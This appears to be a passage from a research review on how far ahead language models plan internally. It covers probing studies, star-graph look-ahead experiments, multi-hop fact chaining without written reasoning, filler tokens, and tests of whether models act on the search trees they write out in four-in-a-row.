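A probe may find information that the model never uses, or miss information that is present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed both in experiments where the correct result was known.

To show that a probe can miss information in a model's hidden states, Merin made ten copies of each of many math questions, changing only the last digit of one number. Any difference between the hidden states at the end of these prompts must come from that digit. A probe that compared the ten copies identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79 to 88 percent in three models, and did better in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which used one prompt at a time, was right 12 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Even after training on more than 45,000 questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52 percent.

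The same objection applies less to the flat Parity results of Xu and colleagues, although they also rest on failed probes. Merin's probes failed on questions with varied wording, but when prompts differed only in their numbers, as in plain additions, an ordinary probe read the numbers with at least 96 percent accuracy. Parity prompts also share the same wording, and the Parity probe succeeded as soon as the model had counted the last digit. The model also performed at chance when it had to answer without writing out any steps. Given all this evidence, the answer was probably absent when the probes failed. The evidence for absence is weaker in mathematics and general knowledge, where the questions vary much more.

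Merin also found the opposite problem, in which a probe can read information from a hidden state but replacing that state doesn't change the answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires finding the country without writing it. From layer 12 onward, a probe at the last token could identify the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy. Yet when Merin replaced the hidden state there with one from a sentence about a different country, the answer didn't change. Replacing an earlier hidden state did change it, so the model had already used the information elsewhere.

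Dong and colleagues leave open whether the properties they predicted influence the response. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped hidden states, the animal in the story seldom changed. This gives reason to doubt such an influence for story animals, although the two teams used different models.

A hidden state may also contain future information only as a by-product of predicting the next token. This is Wu, Morris and Levine's breadcrumbs explanation, and it fits the Madison Square Garden example well. Features for New York help the model predict "New" and remain useful for "York" one token later, so a probe would find "York" in the hidden state even if training had never encouraged the model to prepare for it. The probe can't distinguish such a by-product from pre-caching, because it doesn't show why training put the information there.

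Length is harder to classify. The direction found by Sheng and colleagues is present when the chain of thought begins, but it affects the marker that ends the chain, perhaps thousands of tokens later. This could be pre-caching, but an estimate of difficulty may also help the model choose its first few words, so the signal could start as a by-product of that choice.

### When intermediate results appear in arithmetic

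Arithmetic allows a more direct test of when a model works out its results, because each result has a definite value. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024; published in 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*) uses trained probes to find when each value becomes readable in the model's internal states. A problem might give B = 2 + 3 and A = 1 + B and ask for A. The model then has to find that B is 5 before it can find that A is 6.

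Kudo and colleagues report accuracies including 17.9 and 50.5 percent before the chain of thought. During it, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 percent. As in the Parity results, a value becomes reliably readable around the time the model writes the step that produces it.

The 50.5 percent is too high for guessing among ten digits, though, and might mean that the model often works out a value early. Merin examined this possibility using the same kind of problem. When the model had to answer directly, an ordinary probe recovered the intermediate result at the end of the prompt with up to 58 percent accuracy. But the probe may have estimated the result itself from traces of the original numbers.

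To test whether the model used an early result, Merin swapped all the hidden states at the five positions between the equation for B and the token just before the answer, using pairs of problems. If the model carried B's value forward through those positions, the swap should have changed the answer to match the new value of B. This happened in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. Swapping the hidden states at one of the original numbers changed the answer as predicted in 88 to 90 percent of pairs.

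The model therefore doesn't seem to carry the intermediate result forward by itself, and may instead go back to the equation when it needs the value. But in 8 percent of pairs with different answers, the exchange produced the other problem's answer, so the model may sometimes begin to form the final answer slightly early. These tests cover direct answers. Merin's method was inconclusive for problems with a chain of thought.

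### Which disagreements are real?

Early answers appear in some experiments and not in others because the experiments use different kinds of tasks. Xu and colleagues used the same model and the same type of probe on CommonsenseQA and Parity, and found early signs of the answer only on CommonsenseQA. A model can often recognize a likely answer to a knowledge question at once. In Parity, the answer depends on every digit, so a partial calculation is no better than a guess. Length predictions were good on Parity and poor on Cycle because only the Parity prompt shows how long the solution will be.

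The results appear to conflict with those of Afzal and colleagues because the two studies predicted different things. Afzal and colleagues predicted whether the model's answer would be right, while Xu and colleagues predicted which answer it would give. Both results can hold for the same hidden state, which might indicate that the model will probably get a long Parity problem wrong without containing any information about whether the count is even or odd.

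The disagreement over solution length is harder to resolve. Sheng and colleagues trained their probes on one set of competition problems, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 12 tasks together and evaluated them on each task separately. A probe scores better in the first setup if it can tell easy problems from hard ones, but the second requires finer distinctions. The models and probes also differed, so it is unclear how much the results would still differ if both teams tested the same problems. Even the more favorable result concerns only a solution's length, not its content.

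None of these probes tested whether a general-purpose model encodes which steps its answer requires. In the apple problem, a model could have encoded that Walter's number was necessary without having computed that Judy has 9 apples, and a probe for the final answer would miss that plan. Ye and colleagues did probe for necessary quantities, but in small networks trained on a single kind of problem.

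Running the same test on a general model would help explain Aoki's finding. Researchers could train a probe to identify from the hidden states which premises the answer requires, and apply it just before the model chooses between Walter and Judy's mother. If the probe succeeded when the answer was still many steps away and the model still chose the mother, the hidden states would contain the information but the model would not be using it. If the probe succeeded only near the answer, limited look-ahead would be the more likely cause, though researchers would still need to swap hidden states to confirm it.

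## How many steps ahead can a model work out without writing them down?

Researchers can test for look-ahead without probes by giving a model a problem that requires several steps and letting it write only the answer. If it does better than guessing, it must have worked out those steps internally. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that GPT-4o could learn to plan five steps ahead on a path-finding task, and that GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing three solved examples. Much smaller networks have reached 20 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, so what a model learns in training seems to matter more than its number of layers.

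### The star-graph task

A graph is a set of points, or nodes, with links between some of them. In a star graph, several branches of equal length extend from one central node. Here node 7 is the center of three branches with three nodes each:

- 7 – 4 – 9 – 2
- 7 – 1 – 8 – 5
- 7 – 3 – 6 – 0

The model receives the links of these branches in random order, such as "8 5, 7 3, 9 2, 1 8, 7 4, 6 0, 4 9, 3 6, 7 1", followed by the source, 7, and a target, say 5. It must name the first node on the path from 7 to 5.

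The candidates are 4, 1 and 3. The easiest way to choose is to trace back from the target, node 5. Node 5 connects to 8, 8 connects to 1, and 1 connects to 7, so the answer is 1. A solver could also follow all three branches outward until one reaches 5, but that means keeping track of three paths at once.

Surface cues don't help, because each candidate appears in exactly two links, one of which also contains 7, and the node numbers and the order of the links are random. In the apple problems, a model can match a name, but here no link contains both the target and a candidate.

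Xu, Jettkant and Ruis start with three nodes per branch because a model could solve the task without look-ahead if there were only two. One link would contain both nodes, so if the branch were 7 – 1 – 5, the model could find the link that contains 5 and copy the other number.

Depth here means the number of nodes per branch, which is counted as the number of planning steps. Finding the answer takes one fewer lookup than that. At depth three, for example, the model has to get from node 5 to node 8 and then from node 8 to node 1, which is two lookups. GPT-5.4's seven steps therefore correspond to six lookups.

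### Why ordinary training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* and found that models failed at it. They trained networks to write the whole path, here 7, 1, 8, 5, using 200,000 graphs of the same shape. The networks learned to reproduce every path in the training data. On new graphs of that shape, they did about as well as picking a branch at random, which is right half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five. A pretrained GPT-2 failed in the same way, and so did Mamba, a type of network that does not use attention.

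The cause was the training method, which shows the model the correct earlier nodes while it learns to predict each one. Once the model has seen "7, 1", it can find 8 by looking up the link that leads outward from 1, without considering the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

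The shortcut works for every node except the first. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that because the model can use the shortcut to predict the rest of the path, only the first node's token trains it to find the right branch. Pre-caching can't help, because the later nodes are easy to predict without preparation.

Learning from that one token is hard because a single wrong operation sends the trace somewhere arbitrary, so a partly correct method does no better than guessing. Suppose a network could perform any of ten operations at each lookup, only one of which is correct. There are 100 combinations for two lookups, 10,000 for four and a million for six. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of operations.

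Three experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave trained models a randomly chosen neighbor of the center and let them continue. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

In the second, they trained models to write the path in reverse, from the target to the center. Finding each node then takes one lookup, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task.

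In the third, they replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token, which made the shortcut impossible. Most of these models could not learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, some learned to find the path and succeeded on new graphs too. So the networks could look ahead, but they had not learned to do so from ordinary training.

### Learning from easier cases first

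In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had much more success by changing the training problems. They trained small six-layer networks to name only the next node, on graphs with up to 41 nodes that included more varied shapes than stars. They defined look-ahead as the number of steps a solver must search to tell the correct path from the wrong ones. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, for example, the look-ahead is two even when the target is ten steps away.

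The researchers compared several sets of training problems. Randomly generated graphs usually need a look-ahead of only one or two, and a network trained on them did badly when the look-ahead was five. Another set, built so that shortcuts would not work, contained every look-ahead from 1 to 20 equally often. After 883 million examples, the network trained on this balanced set was almost perfect at every look-ahead up to 20, the largest that fit in its input. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis describe the result more cautiously, as at least 15 steps.

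Easy problems probably help because they let a network learn one operation at a time. The network can learn a single lookup from the easiest problems and then repeat it for slightly harder ones, instead of having to find six correct operations at once. But it may not learn to repeat the lookup indefinitely. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond.

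Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network 14 times for each graph size, and even with balanced training, the share of runs that succeeded fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger did not reliably help them learn graphs with 31 nodes. Letting them write out a depth-first search did not reliably help either, although that version of the task needed only three layers. All these networks were tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

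### How a network can look more than one step ahead per layer

Tracing a path one link at a time takes at least one layer per lookup, because a layer's attention can fetch only what the hidden states of other tokens already contain. A network that starts from node 5 has to find node 8 in one layer before it can look for node 8's neighbor in the next. With eight layers, it could complete at most eight lookups, and probably fewer, since some layers are used for other computations.

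Merging parts of the path is much faster. The table uses a chain of nine nodes, A to I, where each node leads to the next, and shows how far ahead the hidden state for A could reach after each layer.

| After layer | Steps covered | Node known to be ahead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B |
| 2 | 2 | C |
| 3 | 4 | E |
| 4 | 8 | I |

At the second layer, A's hidden state already identifies B, so attention can fetch from B's hidden state the fact that C comes next. At the third layer, A can fetch from C's hidden state, which by then identifies E. The distance doubles with each layer because all nodes extend their own parts of the path at the same time, including nodes that turn out to be irrelevant.

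The apple problems allow the same trick. If Judy has 2 more apples than Walter and Walter has 2 more than Peggy, a network can combine these facts into "Judy has 4 more than Peggy" before it has worked out how many apples Peggy has.

Saparov and colleagues found that their networks had learned a form of this method. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then checked whether the important ones joined parts of the path. Path-merging accounted for almost all the examples they examined in the trained networks, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained one. The networks did not always join the longest parts available, since they had more layers than they needed. This may be why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed beyond 14.

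In that study's main networks, unlike in ordinary language models, each token could attend to all the others, including later ones. In an ordinary model, the hidden state of a link near the start of the list can't include information from later links. The researchers also tried a more standard design, which had the same growing difficulty with larger graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, calculated how far such merging can reach in principle. They proved that for any number of layers k from three upward, there is a network that searches a graph with a look-ahead of

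1 + 2^(k − 3) steps.

A model with four layers can work out 3 steps, one with six layers can work out 9, one with eight can work out 33, and one with twelve can work out 513. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can produce a working search method, but only in two-layer networks given carefully prepared data. Those networks explore one link at a time and write down each move.

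### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that the earlier studies reached opposite results because they tested different abilities. Saparov and colleagues showed that a network can learn to carry out a long internal search when suitable training guides it. It remained unclear whether a model could discover such a method without easier cases to learn from.

They therefore trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, which removed the easier problems. The model wrote only the first node, because the later nodes had allowed the Clever Hans cheat. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

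Accuracy alone would be misleading, because guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. Where k is the number of branches, the researchers define

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect performance gives 1. An accuracy of 70 percent is a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

A model counts as able to plan at a given depth if its skill is significantly above zero for at least one of the five branch counts. A model that guesses has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing for any one branch count. The table shows how many of the five branch counts each model passed after training at each depth. A dash means the researchers had already stopped at a shallower depth.

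| Model | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 8 layers | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Nearly every passing result had a skill of at least 0.96, and nearly every failing result was close to zero. Vastly increasing the size from the small network's 1.6 million parameters and pretraining on ordinary text added only two steps. Graph size was not the obstacle, since GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six nodes but solved a 31-node graph with ten branches of three nodes.

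The small network's failure at depth four also fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's results. When they varied the number of branches, each branch had four nodes beyond the center. They may have missed the success at depth three simply because their branches were too long, although training on the whole path could also explain it.

### Two stages of training

The small network first learned to name any neighbor of the source, which raised its accuracy to the level of guessing among those neighbors. In the example above, it would answer 4, 1 or 3, whatever the target was. Then either its accuracy jumped to almost perfect, or it began to memorize the training graphs and its accuracy on new graphs did not improve.

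With ten branches, the smaller model did not complete the first stage. Its skill was slightly below zero because it sometimes named nodes that were not neighbors of the source. The larger pretrained models always completed the first stage; when they failed, it was at the second. They could handle more branches but still had difficulty finding the full method.

Adding layers did not remove this obstacle. Versions of the small network with 16 and 32 layers also failed at depth four, which requires only three lookups, and the 64-layer Qwen3-32B failed at depth six, which requires five. At one or two layers per lookup, each network would have had plenty of layers left over.

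The results at depth five also suggest that training sometimes fails to find the method, and that whether it succeeds may depend partly on luck. Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed only with four. A fixed limit on how many steps a model can carry out would not produce this pattern, since graphs with fewer branches should be no harder.

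The researchers then tested each model at other depths, using the version trained on the hardest graphs it had solved. The version of Qwen3-32B trained at depth five remained above chance at depth eight, even though models trained on depths six, seven and eight never did better than chance. The paper gives eight as the overall limit, but it reports that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would make the limit nine. Either way, the models could carry out more steps than they could learn to plan by training only on problems that deep.

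Performance still declined with depth, and many of the wrong answers were on the correct branch. In the example above, a model that answers 8 instead of 1 has traced back from the target but stopped one lookup too early. Such answers made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on graphs deeper than those it had trained on. They can push skill below zero, because a model that always stops too early is never right and so does worse than guessing. The larger models made proportionally fewer errors of this kind, perhaps because they had learned several methods at once.

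Attention patterns in the small network also suggest that it traced back from the target, though the researchers did not alter these patterns to test whether its answers depended on them. In the clearest cases, its early layers attended mostly to the target and its later layers to nodes nearer the source. This looks more like following one link at a time than the path-merging that Saparov and colleagues found.

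Writing out the trace removed most of the difficulty. The researchers trained the models to list the nodes from the target back to the answer, here 5, 8, 1. The pretrained models needed only about 20 training updates to do this almost perfectly, even at depth 20, the greatest depth tested. (Training can also move some of these written steps back inside the network, which took the small network to depth six with two branches.)

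### What "above chance" does not show

OpenAI does not offer training for GPT-5.4, so Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested it by prompting, with its reasoning turned off. The table gives its skill averaged over the five branch counts.

| Prompt | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Three solved examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

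By the researchers' standard, GPT-5.4 could plan five steps ahead without examples and seven with them. A model can meet this standard without solving such problems reliably. It needs to pass for only one branch count, and with ten branches and 100 test problems, 26 correct answers are enough. At depth six, with ten branches and three solved examples, GPT-5.4's skill of 0.36 means that it was right about 42 percent of the time.

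The same standard can also understate what a model can do. With two branches and 100 problems, even 70 correct answers would not be enough to pass. By this standard, GPT-5.4 without examples failed at depth six because it did not pass for any single branch count. But its scores imply that it answered about 207 of the 500 problems correctly, when guessing would give about 138. That difference is extremely unlikely to be luck, so GPT-5.4 had some ability to plan six steps ahead without examples. The same calculation gives about 167 correct answers at depth seven, which is weaker evidence, and 134 at depth eight, which is no better than guessing.

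Skill also counts only complete traces. A model that correctly traced five of the seven links needed to solve a graph would get no credit, even though it had looked further ahead than a model that solved every graph of depth three.

The training figures aren't a fair comparison between models either, because the small network was trained on 100,000 graphs, the larger Qwen models on 2,000 and GPT-4o on only 100. The researchers found that more data did not get the open models past their limits, but they could not afford a large test on GPT-4o. Their conclusion that size adds little depth therefore rests partly on GPT-5.4, which was not trained on the task.

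### Chains of facts

In a star graph, the model can read every link in the prompt, but many ordinary questions require it to remember one fact and use it to find another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so that the models could not have already seen the combined answer. Without writing anything down, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training.

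In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on real facts. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model had to answer immediately. Greenblatt combined unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers, and designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

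| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On chains of four facts, every model scored at or near chance. Missing knowledge can't explain much of this. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the individual facts right, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing, but it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately.

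The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a little under 10 percent.

Models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with every possible answer to each part of a question, such as the physics Nobel winner for each year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model was perfect on chains of two and three lookups and right more than 75 percent of the time on chains of four. Recalling a fact from training partway through a chain seems to be harder than finding one in the prompt. A star graph requires only lookups in the prompt, which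 may be why GPT-5.4 could manage six lookups.

Whether a model has to look up facts in sequence also matters. Models were better at adding several remembered numbers than at following a chain with the same number of facts. A model can look up all the numbers in a sum in parallel, but each lookup in a chain depends on the result of the one before.

### Extra tokens without extra reasoning

The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from tests with filler, which is meaningless text placed between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two facts and from 18 to 34 percent on three. It raised Opus 4's accuracy on two facts from 17 to 31 percent.

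Filler also helps with mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt reports that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45 to 51 percent. Earlier research found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

The filler numbers contain no intermediate results, but the model can store results in its hidden states as it processes the numbers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Attention carried information from the question through the filler to the answer, and swapping the hidden states at the filler positions between two problems also swapped the answers.

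Filler tokens let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't allow a longer sequence of calculations that each depend on the one before. Information from the question still passes through the same number of layers before it reaches the answer. Writing down an intermediate result avoids this limit.

Repeating the problem helped about as much as filler in these experiments. One likely reason it helps is that tokens in the second copy can attend to everything in the first, including parts that come later in the problem. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave each list of links only once, so GPT-5.4 might plan more than seven steps ahead if it saw the list several times.

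Greenblatt also tested models on math problems that they had to answer immediately. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes. For the best models, this time had been doubling roughly every nine months, and at that rate it would reach about nine minutes by late 2026. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes. The minutes also can't be converted into a number of steps, because a problem that takes a person several minutes may consist mostly of calculations that a network can do in parallel.

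## When a model writes out a deep search, does it act on it?

A reasoning model that writes out its reasoning during a board game can list moves and replies any number of turns ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models write such sequences, but that their moves mostly look as if the models had considered only the board right after their own move.

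### Turning a chain of thought into a search tree

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in an unbroken line, in any direction, wins. Pieces can go on any empty square, whereas in Connect Four they drop to the bottom of a column. Chen and colleagues chose the game because it is probably rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to play from memory. Psychologists had already studied how people play it.

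The researchers entered 27 models in a tournament, counting different effort settings of the same model separately. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. The main analysis covers the 14 entries whose full chains of thought were visible, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide only summaries of their proprietary models' reasoning. The 14 entries included versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, as well as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and produced 9,696 chains of thought.

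GPT-5 then converted each chain of thought into a search tree. The tree starts from the current board and has a branch for every move the model considered making. The opponent's replies that the model mentioned go below each candidate move, followed by the model's answers to those replies, and so on. Suppose a model writes that it could play on (2,4), after which the opponent might play on (1,3) or (2,2), and that it could also play on (0,3). The tree then has two candidate moves, (2,4) and (0,3), and only (2,4) has replies below it.

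To check GPT-5's conversion of chains of thought into trees, a person drew the trees for 140 chains by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the hand-drawn one in 98.6 percent of cases and was identical to it in 75.0 percent. When the two differed, they typically differed by a single move.

The hand-drawn trees were wide and shallow. They contained 800 candidate moves, 186 replies by the opponent and 164 later moves, so at least three-quarters of the candidates had no reply. Across all the data, the models' average maximum depths ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies.

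Models that wrote out larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high effort than at medium effort, which suggests that the extra reasoning itself helped. But when Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from depth and breadth together, only breadth, the number of candidate moves, was a significant predictor. This analysis could easily miss a modest benefit from depth, because it included only 14 models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

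### Three rules for valuing a move

To find out which parts of a tree influence a model's choice, the researchers tried to predict its moves using different rules. All the rules score the board by how close each player's pieces are to the center and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours in a row each player has. For each model, the researchers fitted the weights of these features to that model's moves.

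The full-tree rule scores the boards at the ends of the tree and works backward. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, and that the model will choose the best answer for itself. This procedure is known as minimax. The myopic rule scores the board right after each candidate move and ignores everything below it. The discounted rule mixes the two:

value = (1 − γ) × score of the present board + γ × value of the best continuation

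Here "best" means best for whichever player moves next, and a board with nothing below it in the tree keeps its score. This is the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1.

The table shows a small tree with invented scores, where higher numbers are better for the model. Move A looks stronger at first but allows a damaging reply.

| Candidate | Myopic value | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value |
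|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 and 1 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule favors A and the full-tree rule favors B. The discounted rule favors A when γ is below one-sixth and B when γ is above it. For example, A is worth 2.3 and B 1.9 when γ is 0.1, but A is worth −0.5 and B 1.5 when γ is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues turned these values into probabilities by making the chance of each move proportional to e raised to its value. The myopic rule then gives A a 73 percent chance, and the full-tree rule gives it less than 1 percent. If the model plays A, that turn is strong evidence for the myopic rule over the full-tree rule. Combining the evidence from all the turns shows which rule describes the model better.

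### The myopic rule fits best

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that had enough usable trees. Where the two rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule alone on 512. The discounted rule led to the same conclusion, since the best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model.

The trees were still informative. A version of the score that included every legal move, even those the model hadn't mentioned, predicted worse than the myopic rule. The difference was largest for models that considered few moves. Their decisions seem to depend in large part on which moves they consider.

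Chen and colleagues also tested whether their choice of board features favored the myopic rule, by substituting a more general set that counts every mixture of pieces on every possible line of four. The myopic rule still fit better for every model, and γ was zero for ten of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. If the model wrote any replies to a move, a γ of 0.44 means that nearly half of the move's value comes from what follows it. The paper's claim that models ignore deeper moves "entirely" is therefore too strong for at least one model.

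The myopic rule also includes some look-ahead, because it gives a low score to positions where the opponent has an unblocked three in a row and can win on the next turn. A model might avoid such a position by working out the opponent's reply, but the myopic rule would predict the same choice. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often, so seeing simple threats matters in this game.

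The full-tree rule may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because it compares moves that the model searched to different depths. Suppose one move scores 3, but the opponent's best reply lowers that to 1. Another move scores 2, and the model wrote out no replies to it. The full-tree rule prefers the second move only because those replies are missing. If models write out more replies to the moves they are likely to play, the rule will tend to undervalue those moves.

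The fitting procedure may partly correct this problem, since it lets threats count more or less for the player about to move. The researchers also simulated players that followed one rule or the other, and their method identified both correctly for 12 of the 13 models. This shows the method would detect a model that used minimax on its written tree. It might not detect one that used deeper moves less systematically, for example by playing any move for which it had found a winning continuation.

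### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A second experiment, on three of the models, didn't depend on these scoring rules. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph of a chain of thought with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of every move it mentioned. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model being tested the shortened text as its own reasoning, and had it state a move immediately.

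The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the model could otherwise have copied its answer from them. When they deleted only these paragraphs, the move changed on at most 2.1 percent of turns. The table shows how often it changed when they deleted more.

| What was missing, besides the final decision | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
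| Everything about the largest rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, with shallow paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, with shallow and some deeper paragraphs restored | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written reasoning therefore affects which move the model chooses, and the shallow paragraphs about the chosen move are nearly enough to preserve that choice. Restoring deeper paragraphs reduced how often the choice changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

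The researchers restored shallow paragraphs, which mentioned only moves the model could make immediately, and deeper paragraphs, which mentioned only the opponent's replies. They never restored a paragraph containing a sentence such as "If I play (2,4), they block at (2,5) and I win at (1,3)", which mentions moves at three depths, so they did not test what a complete line of play adds. But the models kept their moves on more than 95 percent of turns without any such paragraphs, so they didn't need to reread them on those turns.

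The models may still have needed the deeper search when they first wrote the reasoning. After working through several replies, a model might write "So (2,4) wins by force." This sentence counts as shallow because it mentions only the first move, but it reports the result of the deeper search. Restoring the sentence gives the model the conclusion without the steps behind it. The experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores its deep search from one that summarizes the search and relies on the summary.

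Researchers could separate these possibilities in two ways. They could restore only the shallow paragraphs that come before any deeper ones, since these can't contain the deeper search's results. They could also edit a deep line so that the opponent's reply wins, remove any later summary and let the model continue. If the model acts on its search, it should then abandon the move.

Deletion also tends to understate the importance of any one passage. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or removing a single step often made little difference, even when the step was important, because the model could recover the answer from the rest of the chain. The same may be true in four-in-a-row, where the models still played the chosen move on 40 to 68 percent of turns after everything about it was deleted. The opening description of the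 board may sometimes have mentioned the square as a threat, or the model may have found the move again without writing anything.

A model may also write out some of its deep search after it has already chosen a move. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each possible answer after every step of a chain of thought. On a range of tasks, reasoning models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before the end, and the later steps did not change its probability. The same measurement in four-in-a-row would show whether a move's probability falls when the model finds a strong reply to it.

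### How far ahead people plan

Chen and colleagues contrast their results with *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that people plan four to six plies ahead in the same game. People's search trees can't be observed directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred them from the moves people made. They built a program that scores boards, extends the most promising lines, drops weak ones and sometimes overlooks a feature, then adjusted it to play as much like each person as possible.

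The planning depth is the number of moves in the sequence that the program rates best for both players. The program predicted 40.8 percent of moves in games between people. Its search time correlated with how long people took, and the squares it searched resembled those that people looked at. Its predictions were worse without the search, so people seem to act on some look-ahead in this game.

The figure of four to six plies is less certain, and it is higher than people's own accounts and some earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that random errors in the program accumulate along each line, so the first few moves form a concrete plan and the later moves a looser one. The program also often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives a lower depth. Some of the four to six plies may therefore not have influenced the move.

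The depth figures for people and models also measure different things. The figure for people comes from a program fitted to their moves, while the figure for language models counts only the moves they named in writing. The models may have worked out other moves inside a forward pass. Fitting the same program to the moves of both, without looking at what the models wrote, would give a fairer comparison.

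People get better at the game both by planning deeper and by overlooking fewer features. Over five sessions, 30 participants gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate skill. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. When another group had more time for each move, their estimated depth increased but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. Chen and colleagues' statement that deeper search drives human expertise omits the role of attention.

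Beginners look much more like the language models. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games, each only once. They compared the 9,892 moves with those of two programs. One looked a single step ahead and considered how much each move helped the player and hindered the opponent. The other searched about five steps ahead and used a more refined score. The one-step program predicted people's moves better overall and was the best match in 37 of 41 games. Toward the end of a game, when fewer moves were left, programs that looked further ahead predicted people's moves about as well.

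Collins and colleagues consider this a sensible way to approach a new game. The one-step program still judged games reasonably well while evaluating about 500 times fewer boards than the deeper one.

Practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference between one step and four to six. The participants in the earlier study gained only about one ply between the first session and the fifth. Unless people learn most of their look-ahead in the first few games, part of the difference must come from the programs researchers used to estimate look-ahead.

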